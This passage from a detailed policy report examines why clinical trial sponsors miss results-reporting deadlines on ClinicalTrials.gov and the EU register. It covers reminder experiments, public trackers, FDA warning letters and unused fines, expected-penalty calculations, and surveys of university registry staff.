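The same experiment gives some evidence about why authors leave results unreported. Of the results already public, 64% were null, meaning the trial had not detected an effect. The results that authors supplied after the emails were null about as often. If these authors had been holding back disappointing findings, more of the recovered results should have been null. But the comparison covers only authors who answered, and a null result in economics does not threaten a drug's sales, as one in a clinical trial can.

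The most detailed messages had the least effect. For *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* (2025), Franzen, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues made a report card for each of 155 trials that had ended between 2014 and 2017 at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. Each card showed whether the investigators had registered the trial in time, posted results and published an article, and explained how to fix anything that could still be fixed. In May 2022 the team emailed the cards and a summary of the rules to the 92 investigators responsible, then followed up three times.

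Of the 37 investigators who answered a survey, 73% found the summary of the rules valuable. Over the next year, investigators added links to journal articles on six register entries, but after 155 cards they posted results for only one trial. The study had no control group, so even that one may be a coincidence. Some of the trials had ended eight years earlier, and the team suggests that reminders during a trial or soon after it would work better. The team also struggled to find the right people, and dropped more than a quarter of the 128 investigators it first wrote to, mostly because it could not reach them.

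The table converts each effect into the number of trials a sender must contact to get one extra report. The German rows count registrations instead of reports. The figure for the filled-in forms treats a 6.2-point gain across all hypotheses as a gain in whole studies.

| Study | Message | Compared with | Gain (points) | Trials contacted per extra report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maruani and colleagues, 6 months | Email on the legal duty | No email | 9.9 | 10 |
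| The same, without the 48 trials | Email on the legal duty | No email | 9.2 | 11 |
| Bieselt, 5 weeks | Email on an unfinished draft | No email | 6.6 | 15 |
| Bieselt, 10 weeks | Email on an unfinished draft | No email | 5.4 | 18 |
| Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues | Filled-in results form | No email | 6.2 | 16 |
| Cavanagh and colleagues | List of empty fields | Standard reminder | 1.1 | 91 |
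| Franzen and colleagues | Report card | The same trials before | 0.6 | 155 |

Emails cost so little that even the effect in the last row might justify sending them. But no message in these studies changed the behavior of more than about one recipient in ten, and a register missing a quarter or a third of its due results needs a much bigger change.

### Trackers and the UAEM campaign

A tracker makes a sponsor's record public and gives the sponsor a list of the results it still has to report. The Bennett Institute launched its FDAAA TrialsTracker in 2018. The site applies the Final Rule's criteria to fresh copies of the register. Trials that began before the rule took effect and ended after it often lack the data needed to apply those criteria, so the site uses a rougher method and labels them "probable". It lists a trial as overdue only after allowing the library 30 days to post the results.

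The site also shows an estimate of the largest fine the FDA could have imposed. The calculation assumes that the agency sent a notice the day after the deadline, allows the 30 days the law gives a sponsor to respond, and then adds $11,569 a day. For a report one year overdue, the fine would be about $3.9 million. The true maximum is higher because the institute still uses the 2018 daily amount, which has since risen with inflation.

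Anyone can use the tracker to choose which sponsors to press. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a student campaign group, used it to choose 39 with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026). Several institutions improved notably after UAEM contacted them, while others did not improve or got worse.

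The campaign had no control group, and some of the gain would have come without it. Between 2022 and 2025 the share of due trials with results was already rising across all sponsors, by roughly half a percentage point every three months. The gain is also an average over sponsors, so small ones can change it a lot. If eight or nine of the 39 had ten trials due and each filed one more report, that would produce the whole gain. UAEM had chosen sponsors with a lot left to report, which have more room to improve than others. The campaign may well have prompted some reports, but the average gain is too small and too easily affected by these other factors to show how many.

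### The European register and the British universities

The largest documented rise in reporting took place in Europe. Sponsors of drug trials in the EU have had to enter them on the EU Clinical Trials Register since 2004. In 2012, a European Commission guideline also required sponsors to post results within 12 months of a trial's end. The requirement applied to every trial on the register, however old, except most phase 1 studies, but sponsors faced little penalty for breaking it. The European Medicines Agency, which runs the register, was slow to build the software, and the final date for compliance was pushed back to 21 December 2016.

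Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, downloaded the records of all 31,821 trials on the register in January 2018, 13 months after that date. They judged results to be due for 7,274 trials, and sponsors had posted results for 3,601 of these (49.5%, 95% confidence interval 48.4% to 50.7%). Companies had reported 68.1% of their due trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11.0%. Larger sponsors reported more often, as they do in the United States. The reporting rate was 77.9% for the quarter of trials with the largest sponsors and 18.4% for the quarter with the smallest.

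Of 11,531 trials that every participating country listed as finished, 3,392 (29%) had no completion date, which made it impossible to tell whether their results were due. The team left these trials out, so any missing results from them did not lower a sponsor's score.

The team then built a public tracker for the European register, which it updates every month. The tracker shows each sponsor's reporting rate, rank, and reported and unreported trials. Ranking sponsors took some manual work because the register accepts any spelling of a name. The team had to merge "GSK Ltd" with "GlaxoSmithKline Limited", for example, before counting the company's trials.

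Campaigners used the figures to press universities and politicians. In 2019 the science and technology committee of the British House of Commons called the universities' lack of transparency "deeply disappointing". Universities strengthened their policies. In July 2020 Britain's Health Research Authority said that up to 25% of medicine trials had unreported results. Across the whole European register, Franzen and colleagues report that the share of due trials with results rose from 50% in January 2018 to 84% in September 2023.

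Companies cannot account for all of that. They ran about two thirds of the trials due in the 2018 count. If they had reported every one while non-commercial sponsors stayed at 11%, the overall rate would have reached only about 71%. If the mix of sponsors stayed roughly the same, non-commercial sponsors must have reported at least half of their trials by 2023.

It is harder to say what led sponsors to report. The 84% includes late reports, so it would have risen somewhat anyway as the trials got older. The 2016 deadline also applied to twelve years of trials at once, and some sponsors were probably still working through the backlog in January 2018. The tracker, the campaign, the parliamentary inquiry and the new university policies all came within a few years of one another, and no sponsor was exposed to one without the others.

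A second register, ClinicalTrials.gov, provides a partial comparison. UK universities also use it, mostly for trials that the European register does not accept, such as those of devices. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2021) checked the site in October 2020, when the same universities were making what the paper calls very strong progress on the European register. Of 1,634 trials that had ended more than 13 months earlier, the universities had reported 26 on time (1.6%) and 140 late (8.6%). The other 1,468 (89.8%) had no results on the site.

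British universities' reporting improved on the European register, where there was a tracker and members of parliament were asking questions, but not on ClinicalTrials.gov. If the universities had become more conscientious or hired more staff to deal with registers, some of the improvement should have appeared on both. Keestra and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of political and public pressure over ClinicalTrials.gov, and suggest that the lack of a matching tracker made missing results harder for universities to find. But the two registers also differed in law. The European guideline applied to nearly all the drug trials, while only four of the 1,634 trials on the American site were in breach of FDAAA. Some trials may also appear on both registers with results on only one. The comparison therefore makes a general change in universities' attitudes unlikely, but it cannot separate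 the effect of public pressure from that of the reporting duty.

The universities could have reported the old trials, although the Charité investigators found that trials that ended years ago are difficult to report. Imperial College London posted one set of results on ClinicalTrials.gov more than 16 years after primary completion. It had reported 39% of its due trials there, compared with 8% at Oxford.

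A tracker may do little without the other pressure used in Europe. The same institute has tracked American sponsors since 2018, but their on-time reporting rate hardly changed between 2019 and 2022. The European gains also did not carry over to the EU's newer transparency law, which sponsors have often broken. The pressure in Europe had focused on specific trials on one register.

### A compliance programme at Johns Hopkins

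The Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine improved far more than the national figures did. In 2015 it found that 339 of its 774 trials with registration or reporting duties (44%) were not in compliance. After it set up a programme to support its researchers, the figure fell to 32 of 1,304 (2%) in 2020, according to Franzen and colleagues. They report that staff in such programmes at American universities audit the register for problem records and get them corrected, remind researchers before deadlines, write and enforce policies, and provide training.

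The Final Rule came into force halfway through this period and may have helped, but it applied to every university, and in the 2022 count by Long and Fox, universities and similar sponsors were still missing 27% of their due results. A national trend therefore explains little of the fall at Johns Hopkins. Selection is a bigger concern, because an institution that pays for such a programme has already decided that compliance is important, and one ordered to do the same might get less from it. Institutions whose programmes failed are also less likely to write about them. Even so, the fall of 42 points is several times larger than the improvement from any email, and it seems likely that having staff whose job is to file the reports accounted for much of it.

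### The journals' rule on registration

In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, began to refuse papers on trials that researchers had not registered. Registrations jumped within months. The journals needed no inspectors or fines to enforce the rule, because researchers wanted to publish in them and editors only had to ask for a registration number.

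Part of the jump came from a one-time backlog, because researchers also had to register trials that were already under way. Growing public anger over hidden drug trials may have persuaded some companies to register anyway.

The economists Abrams, Libgober and List (2020) later concluded in *Research Registries* that the success of other sciences' registers in solving the main problems is "largely a myth". They propose barring researchers from registering trials that have already finished. In their economic model, this could raise the share of trials that are registered, since nobody could wait for the results before deciding whether to register. They also suggest linking registration to the application for ethics approval, which researchers need before they can start.

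In the German experiment, two thirds of the registrations that followed an email came after the trial had begun. Under the first proposal, a register that refused all late entries would have lost these registrations, unless the threat of refusal had led researchers to register earlier.

Under a strategy called Make It Public, Britain's Health Research Authority is to register trials itself once they have passed ethics review, so that researchers no longer have to remember. Campaigners at TranspariMED complained in *New study suggests that simple nudges could improve clinical trial registration* that the authority had not yet done this. They say that reminders can reduce the number of unregistered trials, but that only registration by the authority would solve the problem completely.

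The journals never made the same demand about results. Keestra and colleagues point out that a researcher must have registered a trial to publish it in one of these journals but need not have posted its results on the register, and they want the editors to require both. Sponsors usually meet FDAAA's deadline for registering trials, which the journals also require, but usually miss its deadline for reporting results, which the journals do not. But registering is also much less work than preparing full tables of results, and it is due when a trial team has just formed, while results are due when many of its members may have moved on.

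## Agency files, audits and court rulings: how the deadline was enforced

Since 2007 the FDA has had the power to fine a sponsor thousands of dollars for each day that results stay missing after a formal warning, but by April 2026 it had never fined anyone. It enforces the deadline by letter instead. Since December 2023 it has published those letters, so outsiders can follow a case from the first warning to the last.

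### The steps from a reminder to a fine

The FDA must send a series of letters before it can fine a sponsor for missing the deadline, and nearly every case ends before the last letter.

The mildest letter is a reminder, a step the FDA added in March 2026. It carries no finding about the trial.

The next step is a letter called a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance. Before sending one, FDA staff check whether the law covers the trial and whether its results are overdue, using confidential documents that sponsors have filed with the agency, journal articles and sponsors' websites. The letter tells the sponsor that the trial appears to be in breach and asks it to file the results and reply in writing within 30 days. The agency then reviews the trial again. The FDA (2024) told the campaign group UAEM that it gives more time to sponsors working on the problem "promptly and diligently".

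If the review confirms a violation, the law requires the FDA to issue a formal finding called a Notice of Noncompliance. The agency posts the Notice on its website and sends it to the NIH to add to the register, according to the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory's *Open Up Your Eyes* (2024). The sponsor then has 30 days to file.

A daily fine can begin only after those 30 days. In a March 2026 Pre-Notice to the Canadian drug company Duchesnay, the FDA described a penalty of up to $10,000 for all the violations handled in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day without results. Both amounts rise with inflation, and the daily maximum is now $15,107, according to *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026). The FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution, and the NIH can withhold grants.

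Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*, counted the letters up to 24 April 2026. The Center Square, a news service, reported the same totals and found that none of the cases had led to a fine.

| Step | Number by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reminder | More than 2,200 recipients and 3,000 trials, all on 30 March 2026 |
| Pre-Notice of Noncompliance | 232 since 2013 |
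| Notice of Noncompliance | 8 since 2021 |
| Civil money penalty | 0 |

The FDA sent Pre-Notices unevenly. Reshma Ramachandran of the Yale School of Medicine and colleagues used a freedom of information request to ask for every one sent between 2013 and April 2021, and received 58. They found a first wave in 2013 and 2014, then a long gap until 2020, according to Craven (2021), in *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements*. The Final Rule came into force during that gap, and the first reports under it fell due. Since April 2021 the FDA has sent about 35 a year.

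The FDA has sent very few notices compared with the number of breaches. Long and Fox's figures imply that sponsors had missed the deadline for 8,140 trials by October 2022. Even if every Pre-Notice and formal Notice ever sent had concerned one of those trials, Pre-Notices would have covered fewer than 3% of them, and formal Notices about one in a thousand.

### How long the cases took

The FDA's public table lists all eight Notices and the date the agency wrote to close each case. Two recipients were individual investigators.

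| Recipient | Notice | Case closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | 27 April 2021 | 13 December 2021 | 230 |
| Accuitis | 26 July 2021 | 26 May 2022 | 304 |
| Academic investigator | 31 August 2021 | 20 December 2021 | 111 |
| Ocugen | 15 April 2022 | 1 August 2022 | 108 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | 19 July 2023 | 22 November 2023 | 126 |
| FADOI Foundation | 19 December 2024 | 30 September 2025 | 285 |
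| Mezzion Pharma | 14 March 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 320 |
| Investigator at Fox Chase Cancer Center | 4 August 2025 | No date listed | |

The seven closed cases took a median of 230 days to close. This overstates how long the sponsors took to file, because the library has to check the results before the FDA closes a case. Chapman, a writer for the compliance data company Redica, reports that Acceleron and Accuitis filed within 30 days of their Notices. Their cases stayed open for months afterwards.

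The wait before the Notice was usually longer. Acceleron finished its trial in June 2017, so results were due a year later. The FDA sent a Pre-Notice in July 2020, which the company ignored, and issued the Notice nine months later. This was the first Notice under the law, which was by then more than 13 years old. In the five cases where both dates are public, the FDA sent the Notice 8 to 15 months after the Pre-Notice, although it could have started its review after 30 days.

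The FDA's case against Mezzion lasted more than two years, and the company paid nothing. Mezzion had tested the drug udenafil in adolescents born with only one working heart ventricle. The FDA sent its first warning, a Pre-Notice, on 15 December 2023. Thirteen days later Mezzion entered results in the library's system, but it did not complete the submission despite "extensive email correspondence", according to the FDA's *Notice of Noncompliance* to Mezzion (2025). The agency issued that Notice 15 months after the Pre-Notice. It later closed the case with a short letter in which it said that the company appeared to have addressed the issues (FDA, 2026).

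FADOI, an Italian medical foundation that had tested a blood thinner in cancer patients, did almost the same. The FDA's *Notice of Noncompliance* to FADOI (2024) records that the foundation entered results seven weeks after its Pre-Notice and did not complete the submission either. Duchesnay had last entered results in June 2022, almost four years before the FDA wrote to it. FADOI and Mezzion had also failed to keep their contact details on the register up to date.

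A sponsor that wanted to hide its results would have little reason to enter them in a government database, so these three files look more like unfinished paperwork. Wicks and Clissold, who advise companies on FDA law, explain most missing reports the same way. But three files out of 232 are a small sample, and the FDA chose which sponsors to pursue.

In the Fox Chase case, the trial register named the cancer center as the responsible party, but the FDA decided that the investigator was legally the sponsor and addressed the *Notice of Noncompliance* (2025) to that person alone. Any fine would therefore fall on the doctor, not the hospital, which probably has the staff who know how to file. In other cases the responsible company had gone out of business, and the FDA closed those files without getting any results.

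### The messages and letters of 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FDA reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. That was about 13 times as many trials as its Pre-Notices had covered in 13 years. Recipients averaged fewer than two trials each, so most of the reminders went to sponsors with one or two missing reports.

Because the FDA sent the messages so widely, some may have gone to sponsors that had met their deadline. The agency said that some recipients might only have failed to complete the library's quality check, and a sponsor can file on time and still be answering the library's questions months later. A reminder does little harm to such a sponsor, but a public letter about a possible violation could do more. This is one reason the agency checks each trial by hand before it sends a Pre-Notice.

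The messages asked for voluntary compliance but mentioned fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to The Center Square. Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner of the law firm Hogan Lovells said that they had "not historically seen a lot of enforcement" and that the messages might mean more enforcement was coming. They advise clients who have missed the deadline to file as soon as they can (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). Marty Makary, the commissioner who had announced the campaign, had left office by June (Foley & Lardner, 2026, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*).

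In October the FDA sent noncompliance letters to two small drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex, Russo reported. Duchesnay's trial tested Diclegis, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, in pregnant adolescents. The Bennett Institute's tracker lists the results of the trial, registered as *NCT02045901*, as seven years overdue. Duchesnay had received its Pre-Notice in March, so the October letter was probably a formal Notice. If both October letters were Notices, the total is now ten. Duchesnay's two letters came about seven months apart, a slightly shorter gap than in the earlier cases. The 30 days to correct a violation would have ended by about the end of November, and there has been no report of a fine against either company.

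### How well the letters work

The best argument for relying on letters is that most sponsors seem to act on them. In Ramachandran's files, 57 of the 58 Pre-Notices concerned missing trial information other than registration. The median time from letter to filing was 22 days. Some of these sponsors had been overdue for years, so the letter, or fear of what would follow, very probably prompted them to file.

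The median time does not show what share of the sponsors filed. If it covers all 57, at least half filed within about three weeks. But it may cover only those that filed, in which case the share could be below half.

Eight of the 232 Pre-Notices led to a Notice, so at most 224 sponsors (97%) can have satisfied the FDA after the first letter. The true figure is lower by an unknown amount because it excludes defunct companies, sponsors whose trials turned out to fall outside the law, and recent cases still under review. Some sponsors may also have stopped replying without receiving a second letter.

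Even a much lower share would compare well with the result of the 2014 experiment, in which researchers sent emails about trials and about one in four of those trials had results on the register within six months. The comparison is rough, because the FDA checks that recipients owe a report before it writes to them, and we have no similar group that got no letter. But 22 days is too quick for most of the filings to be coincidence.

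The formal Notices have an even better record, with seven of the eight cases closed by early 2026. UAEM, one of the FDA's harshest critics on this subject, wrote in a white paper that Notices had been "highly successful" at getting sponsors to comply (UAEM). The FDA agrees that its letters work, and the dispute is about why it sends so few.

### UAEM's petition and the FDA's reply

In February 2023 UAEM, with lawyers from a Columbia Law School clinic, filed a citizen petition, a formal request that an agency change its practice. UAEM asked the FDA to send at least 250 Pre-Notices a year until compliance improved, issue more Notices, and fine sponsors that still refused to file. It also asked the agency to reorder its priorities and publish a list of Pre-Notices.

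The FDA responded to UAEM a year later. It granted the request for a public list, and had already posted every earlier Pre-Notice in December 2023. It agreed to consider UAEM's priorities if it ever revised its guidance on fines, and refused the other requests.

The FDA's first reason was limited staff. The people who check trial reporting also review inspections of sponsors and investigators, and the agency wants to put them where they do the most for public health. The FDA said no software can reliably tell which trials the law covers, so staff must read confidential files for each one. This takes real work, and the same difficulty affects outside counts. But the 2026 campaign shows that the problem applies mainly to formal letters. The FDA used an internal analysis to pick out trials that were "highly likely" to be covered and wrote to thousands of sponsors at once. In its 2024 reply,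 the agency did not explain why it could not have done so earlier.

The second reason was the work a fine required. The FDA must prove the violation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. It has to gather documents and choose witnesses before it files a complaint. The sponsor can then demand a hearing before an administrative law judge, and appeal first to a board in the health department and then to a federal court of appeals. All this could cost far more than a $10,000 fine would bring in.

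The third reason was that sponsors mostly comply. FDA inspectors had checked reporting during more than 430 inspections since 2017 and found few problems. This is hard to reconcile with the registry studies, in which about 60% of due reports missed the deadline. Inspectors probably visit mostly sponsors that have business before the agency, and they may count a sponsor that has already filed late as having fixed the problem, which may explain the difference. The FDA also said that fewer than 5% of its Pre-Notices came from inspections and complaints. It finds nearly all its cases by searching data, so the inspections are weak evidence of compliance among sponsors that are never inspected.

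The FDA and UAEM also disagreed about which trials are most important. UAEM wanted the agency to start with NIH-funded trials of approved products, because patients are already taking those drugs and the NIH funds so many trials. The FDA prioritizes trials of unapproved products, sponsors that often break the rules, and trials in vulnerable groups such as children. It argued that doctors can already read about approved products in the label and in the FDA's published reviews, which draw on much fuller data than the register holds.

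This is partly true, as Turner and colleagues' work on antidepressants showed. But a label and a review mostly cover the trials that a company submitted to win approval. Both may omit a trial that ends later, or one that a university runs on an old drug. Since universities miss the deadline more often than companies, these are the trials that the FDA's priorities are most likely to leave out.

Ramachandran also complained that she could see no "rhyme or reason" in the FDA's choice of the first three sponsors to receive Notices, and that the agency did not seem to be using the register to find violations. None of the 58 Pre-Notices had gone to a federal agency, although government bodies other than the NIH leave a larger share of results missing than any other type of sponsor. The FDA may settle such matters with other agencies by phone, but her files contained no record of this.

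UAEM's request for fines was narrower than the critics' rhetoric suggests, covering only sponsors that refused to comply even after a Notice. By the time the FDA replied, it had issued five Notices and all five recipients had complied, so no sponsor met UAEM's test for a fine, except perhaps one that had taken longer than 30 days. The petition's first demand, for more letters, was therefore its strongest. If the letters work as well as both sides believe, sending 250 a year instead of 35 would have brought in hundreds more reports without any hearings.

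The tracker listed about 5,650 due trials without results in April 2025. At 250 letters a year, the FDA would still need more than 22 years to write about each of them once, even if no sponsor missed another deadline.

### Grants and the courts

Losing federal grants would harm a university far more than a fine. The NIH can withhold or deny money to a researcher who has not reported an earlier trial, and it can keep a list of delinquent sponsors, UAEM notes. It has been reluctant to use these powers. A 2022 audit by the health department's inspector general found that the NIH had not made sure researchers reported the results of trials it funded or ran, had taken little action against those who did not, and had continued to fund them. The FDA says it works with the NIH on grant-funded trials that appear to break the reporting rules.

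In Seife v. HHS, science journalist Charles Seife and former FDA official Peter Lurie challenged a gap in the Final Rule. The rule extended the duty to report results to trials of unapproved products only from January 2017. The department read this to mean that an older trial stayed exempt even if the FDA later approved the product, so a company could finish a trial in 2014, win approval in 2016 and never file the results. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the 2007 Act did require results from such trials.

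The ruling narrowed the exemption. In its 2024 reply to UAEM, the FDA described the trials that remain exempt as those that ended before 18 January 2017 and tested a product it has still not approved. Wicks and Clissold's law blog covered the decision under a headline about "decades worth of missing data", though the trials at issue ended within a period of roughly one decade. It is hard to say how many of their sponsors have since filed. The Oxford counts begin with reports due in January 2018, so they exclude these older trials.

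A court can tell the department what the law requires, but it is much harder to make an agency punish violators. When the FDA refused UAEM's request for fines, it cited Heckler v. Chaney, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that generally leaves the choice to enforce to the agency's "absolute discretion". The first sponsor that the FDA tried to fine over trial results could also challenge the fine on constitutional grounds. *Wulferic, LLC v. FDA*, a case note from the Food and Drug Law Institute, describes a suit that a seller of tobacco products filed in Texas in December 2024, arguing that the FDA's practice of imposing fines through its own hearings is unconstitutional. The court decided that it could hear the claim.

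### What a sponsor risks by missing the deadline

At $10,000 a day, a company that doesn't report the results of a small trial appears to face a fine of $3.65 million a year. Estimates of this kind put the potential total at $26 billion by December 2021, of which the FDA had collected $0, according to UW Clinical Trials' *FDA releases their first public Notice of Noncompliance to a Principal Investigator* (2021), which took its figures from the Bennett Institute's tracker.

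Those totals are calculated as if a Notice immediately followed every missed deadline. In practice almost no sponsor receives one, and a sponsor that files a year late without a Notice owes no daily fine.

The expected fine is the largest possible fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The chance of a Notice has been about 1 in 1,000, based on eight Notices and the 8,140 trials that had missed the deadline by October 2022. This overstates the chance, because more trials have become overdue since. No Notice has led to a fine so far, so the table uses an assumed chance of 1 in 10. The first company ignores the Notice for a year after the 30 days run out, while the second files within the 30 days.

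| | Ignores the Notice for a year | Files within 30 days of the Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible fine | $10,000 + 365 × $10,000 = $3,660,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of a Notice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Assumed chance of a fine after a Notice | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected fine | $366 | $1 |

Using the current inflation-adjusted maximum would raise both results by about half.

The cost of preparing a report varies with the size of the trial. If a report takes a week of skilled work, $2,000 is a reasonable guess, which is more than five times the larger expected fine. A company that cared only about money would wait to file until the FDA wrote to it.

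Raising the daily fine would not change the second company's decision, because that company never pays it and risks only the $10,000. To make filing worth $2,000 to that company, the FDA would have to fine one in five sponsors that failed to file, at the full amount. To do the same for the first company, the FDA would need to send only about five or six times as many Notices, with the same 1 in 10 chance of a fine. The daily fine therefore strongly deters sponsors from defying a Notice but does almost nothing to deter them from filing late.

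Once a company receives a Pre-Notice, its expected fine for still not filing rises from $366 to about $12,600, well above the cost of the report. That estimate is based on the eight of 232 Pre-Notice recipients (3.4%) that went on to get a Notice. It is probably too low, since most of the 232 avoided a Notice by filing. The higher expected fine may be part of the reason sponsors that had ignored a deadline for years could file within about three weeks of a letter.

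Most sponsors evidently do not decide whether to report by weighing the expected fine. By October 2022 they had filed 73.5% of due reports, most of them without any letter from the FDA, even though the expected fine for not filing was close to zero. Ethics, habit, university policy or cautious lawyers must account for most of those filings, and many of the sponsors that did not file had probably never worked out the odds of a fine.

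## Surveys and interviews: why sponsors miss the deadline

If few sponsors weigh up the fine, they must be missing the deadline for other reasons. Critics suspect them of hiding unfavourable results. People who work on trials more often describe ordinary failures: too few staff know how to file, nobody is clearly in charge, sponsors misunderstand which trials the law covers, or the library repeatedly returns a report after its quality check. Lawyers and campaigners add that filing late has almost no consequences. Researchers have asked the people responsible for reporting, mostly at universities, about these explanations, and a few have compared the answers with what sponsors did.

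### Staff and policies at American universities

The largest survey, *Clinical trial registration and reporting* (Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues, 2018), ran from November 2016 to March 2017, just before sponsors had to comply with the Final Rule. It covered the administrators who manage universities' accounts on ClinicalTrials.gov. A large university may file through several accounts, one for each school or hospital. The survey got usable answers for 366 of the 783 active accounts (47%), and those 366 held 85% of the studies registered by academic organisations. Of the accounts with 100 or more studies, 87% took part, compared with about a third of those with fewer than 20.

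Only 129 of the 366 accounts (35%) had a policy on reporting results. Among the 287 that assigned any staff to the register, the median was 0.08 of a full-time post, or about three hours a week. 10% planned to hire more people, and only one organisation had ever penalised an investigator. The true figures were probably worse, since organisations with nobody in charge had little reason to answer the survey. One administrator declined, explaining that the organisation had no central staff for the register.

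Three hours a week may be enough for many of these accounts, because they had little to file. More than half had fewer than 20 studies in total, and the median staffing among them was 0.05 of a post, or about 12 working days a year. Alix-Doucet, Vinatier and colleagues (2024) tried to file old results from Rennes University Hospital in France. In *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, they estimated that one report takes about a day on ClinicalTrials.gov. That may be too low, because formatting problems with the safety data blocked all three of their attempts. Even at a week per report, 12 days would cover two reports a year, probably more than such an account usually owes. Yet the smallest sponsors report on time in less than a fifth of cases. They probably lack know-how more than hours, because someone who files one report every few years has to remember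 the date and relearn the system.

In 2023 Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues repeated the survey with 249 earlier respondents, of whom 162 (65%) replied (*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, 2025). The share with a results reporting policy had risen from 35% to 68%, and median staffing from 0.08 to 0.5 of a full-time post.

The staffing figure exaggerates the change because the two samples had different mixes of accounts. Accounts with fewer than 100 studies made up 73% of the first sample. In 2023 such accounts still had a median of 0.05 of a post, so if they had made up 73% again, the overall median could not have reached 0.5. Staffing did grow at the large research universities. Nearly all of those with the NIH's Clinical and Translational Science Awards, which pay for research infrastructure, answered both times. Their median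 rose from 0.25 to 0.60 of a post, and the share with a results policy rose from 48% to 78%.

### What registry staff and investigators blame

The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which works in partnership with the FDA, asked people at universities and companies about obstacles to reporting trial results. It interviewed 26 of them in late 2021 and ran an open online survey the following winter. Of the 191 people who started the survey, 92 finished it. The table lists some of the obstacles respondents selected, as reported in CTTI's *Improving Timely, Accurate, and Complete Registration and Reporting of Summary Results Information* (2024).

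| Obstacle to reporting results | Share of the 92 |
|---|---|
| The responsible person is unsure which trials must report | 57% |
| The responsible person wants to finish all analyses first, so that the register and the journal article agree | 57% |
| The responsible person is unsure of the deadlines | 51% |
| The investigator does not respond | 43% |
| The responsible person fears that journals will refuse results already on the register | 43% |
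| The responsible person is worried about disclosing competitive data | 40% |
| It is unclear what counts as accurate or complete | 34% |
| The responsible person is unconcerned about the consequences | 25% |
| It is unclear in general who is responsible | 12% |

Only one of the 92 was a principal investigator. Most of the others managed registry work, so the table largely records what administrators think is wrong with investigators. An administrator whose emails go unanswered cannot tell whether the investigator is careless, overworked or unwilling.

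There is separate evidence that the confusion is real. When Franzen and colleagues sent Berlin investigators report cards on their trials, the investigators offered 18 corrections, only five of which they found valid. Most of the rest came from misunderstanding the rules or added information that the cards did not cover. The fear about journals is also mistaken, since the leading editors' group accepts papers whose results are already on the register. Still, confusion about the law is unlikely to be the main cause, since most sponsors kept missing the deadline after the Final Rule.

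Few respondents ticked unclear responsibility as a reason, perhaps because the person filling in a survey about the register usually knows whose job it is. But in the earlier survey, by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, 16% of reporting policies gave nobody the task of checking that results came in on time. Only 24% of registration policies dealt with investigators who leave, and one account had 182 registered administrators. *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials* reports interviews with 21 cancer doctors, one of whom described trials spread over 30 or 40 sites with "nobody really in charge of spearheading" publication. FDAAA exempts the earliest of these trials, but later ones also run at many sites.

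The quality check explains less of the lateness, because a sponsor that submits on time meets the deadline however long the check takes. In DeVito and Goldacre's January 2021 count, 650 submitted reports were still in the check, while sponsors had not submitted another 2,764. The check may also discourage some sponsors from starting. In the CTTI survey, 70% of respondents wanted a list of the mistakes that reviewers find most often.

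### What happened when the NIH added consequences

An audit of the NIH comes close to testing whether penalties matter. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported* (2022) covers all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020, half run by the NIH's own scientists and half by outside institutions.

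| | On time | Late | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH's own scientists | 20 | 11 | 5 |
| Outside institutions | 15 | 1 | 20 |

The NIH sent its own scientists reminders starting six months before the deadline, and it sent notices to 15 of the 16 who missed it. It sent outside researchers no advance reminder, and only one of the 21 who missed the deadline got a notice. Reminders and notices may explain why the in-house scientists usually filed in the end. But 16 of 36 still missed the deadline, and the NIH took no action beyond the notices.

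In January 2022 the NIH introduced penalties for its own staff, ranging from a letter of reprimand to dismissal. Later that year it told the auditors that every in-house researcher with results due since then had filed, and that those who received a notice filed within 30 days. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is the agency's own account of a few months when auditors were watching.

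An official explained that the NIH did not withhold grants from outside researchers because doing so would halt funding to the whole institution. Ten of the 21 outside researchers who missed the deadline started another NIH-funded trial before filing the earlier trial's results. Staff who saw this happen would have had good reason to give reporting results a low priority.

### Companies compared with universities

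Companies report results on time more often than universities, 49% against 36% in the 2022 count. If sponsors missed the deadline mainly to hide bad results, companies should do worse, because they have products to protect and universities mostly do not. The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Towards full clinical trial registration and results publication*, a Swiss study of 473 trials, found that registers held results for 54% of completed company trials but only about 3% of those run by investigators.

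Universities, individuals and similar sponsors account for almost 60% of the missed deadlines in the 2022 count, and most of them have no drug to sell. This is strong evidence that concealment by companies is not the main cause of late reporting overall.

Companies' better reporting record is much weaker evidence that they hide nothing, because they also have more staff to file reports, which could mask some concealment. Suppose a lack of capacity makes universities miss the deadline for 64 of every 100 trials and would make companies miss it for 30. Companies in fact miss it for 51, so concealment or something else would have to explain the other 21. The 30 is hypothetical, and nobody knows the true figure.

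The comparison also leaves out many of the trials for which secrecy would be most valuable. The Oxford counts exclude trials with valid delay certificates, and companies accounted for 1,204 of the 1,354 certificates (89%) that DeVito and Goldacre examined. Deliberate withholding would be most likely to show among overdue trials, and companies are less likely than universities to eventually file results for those.

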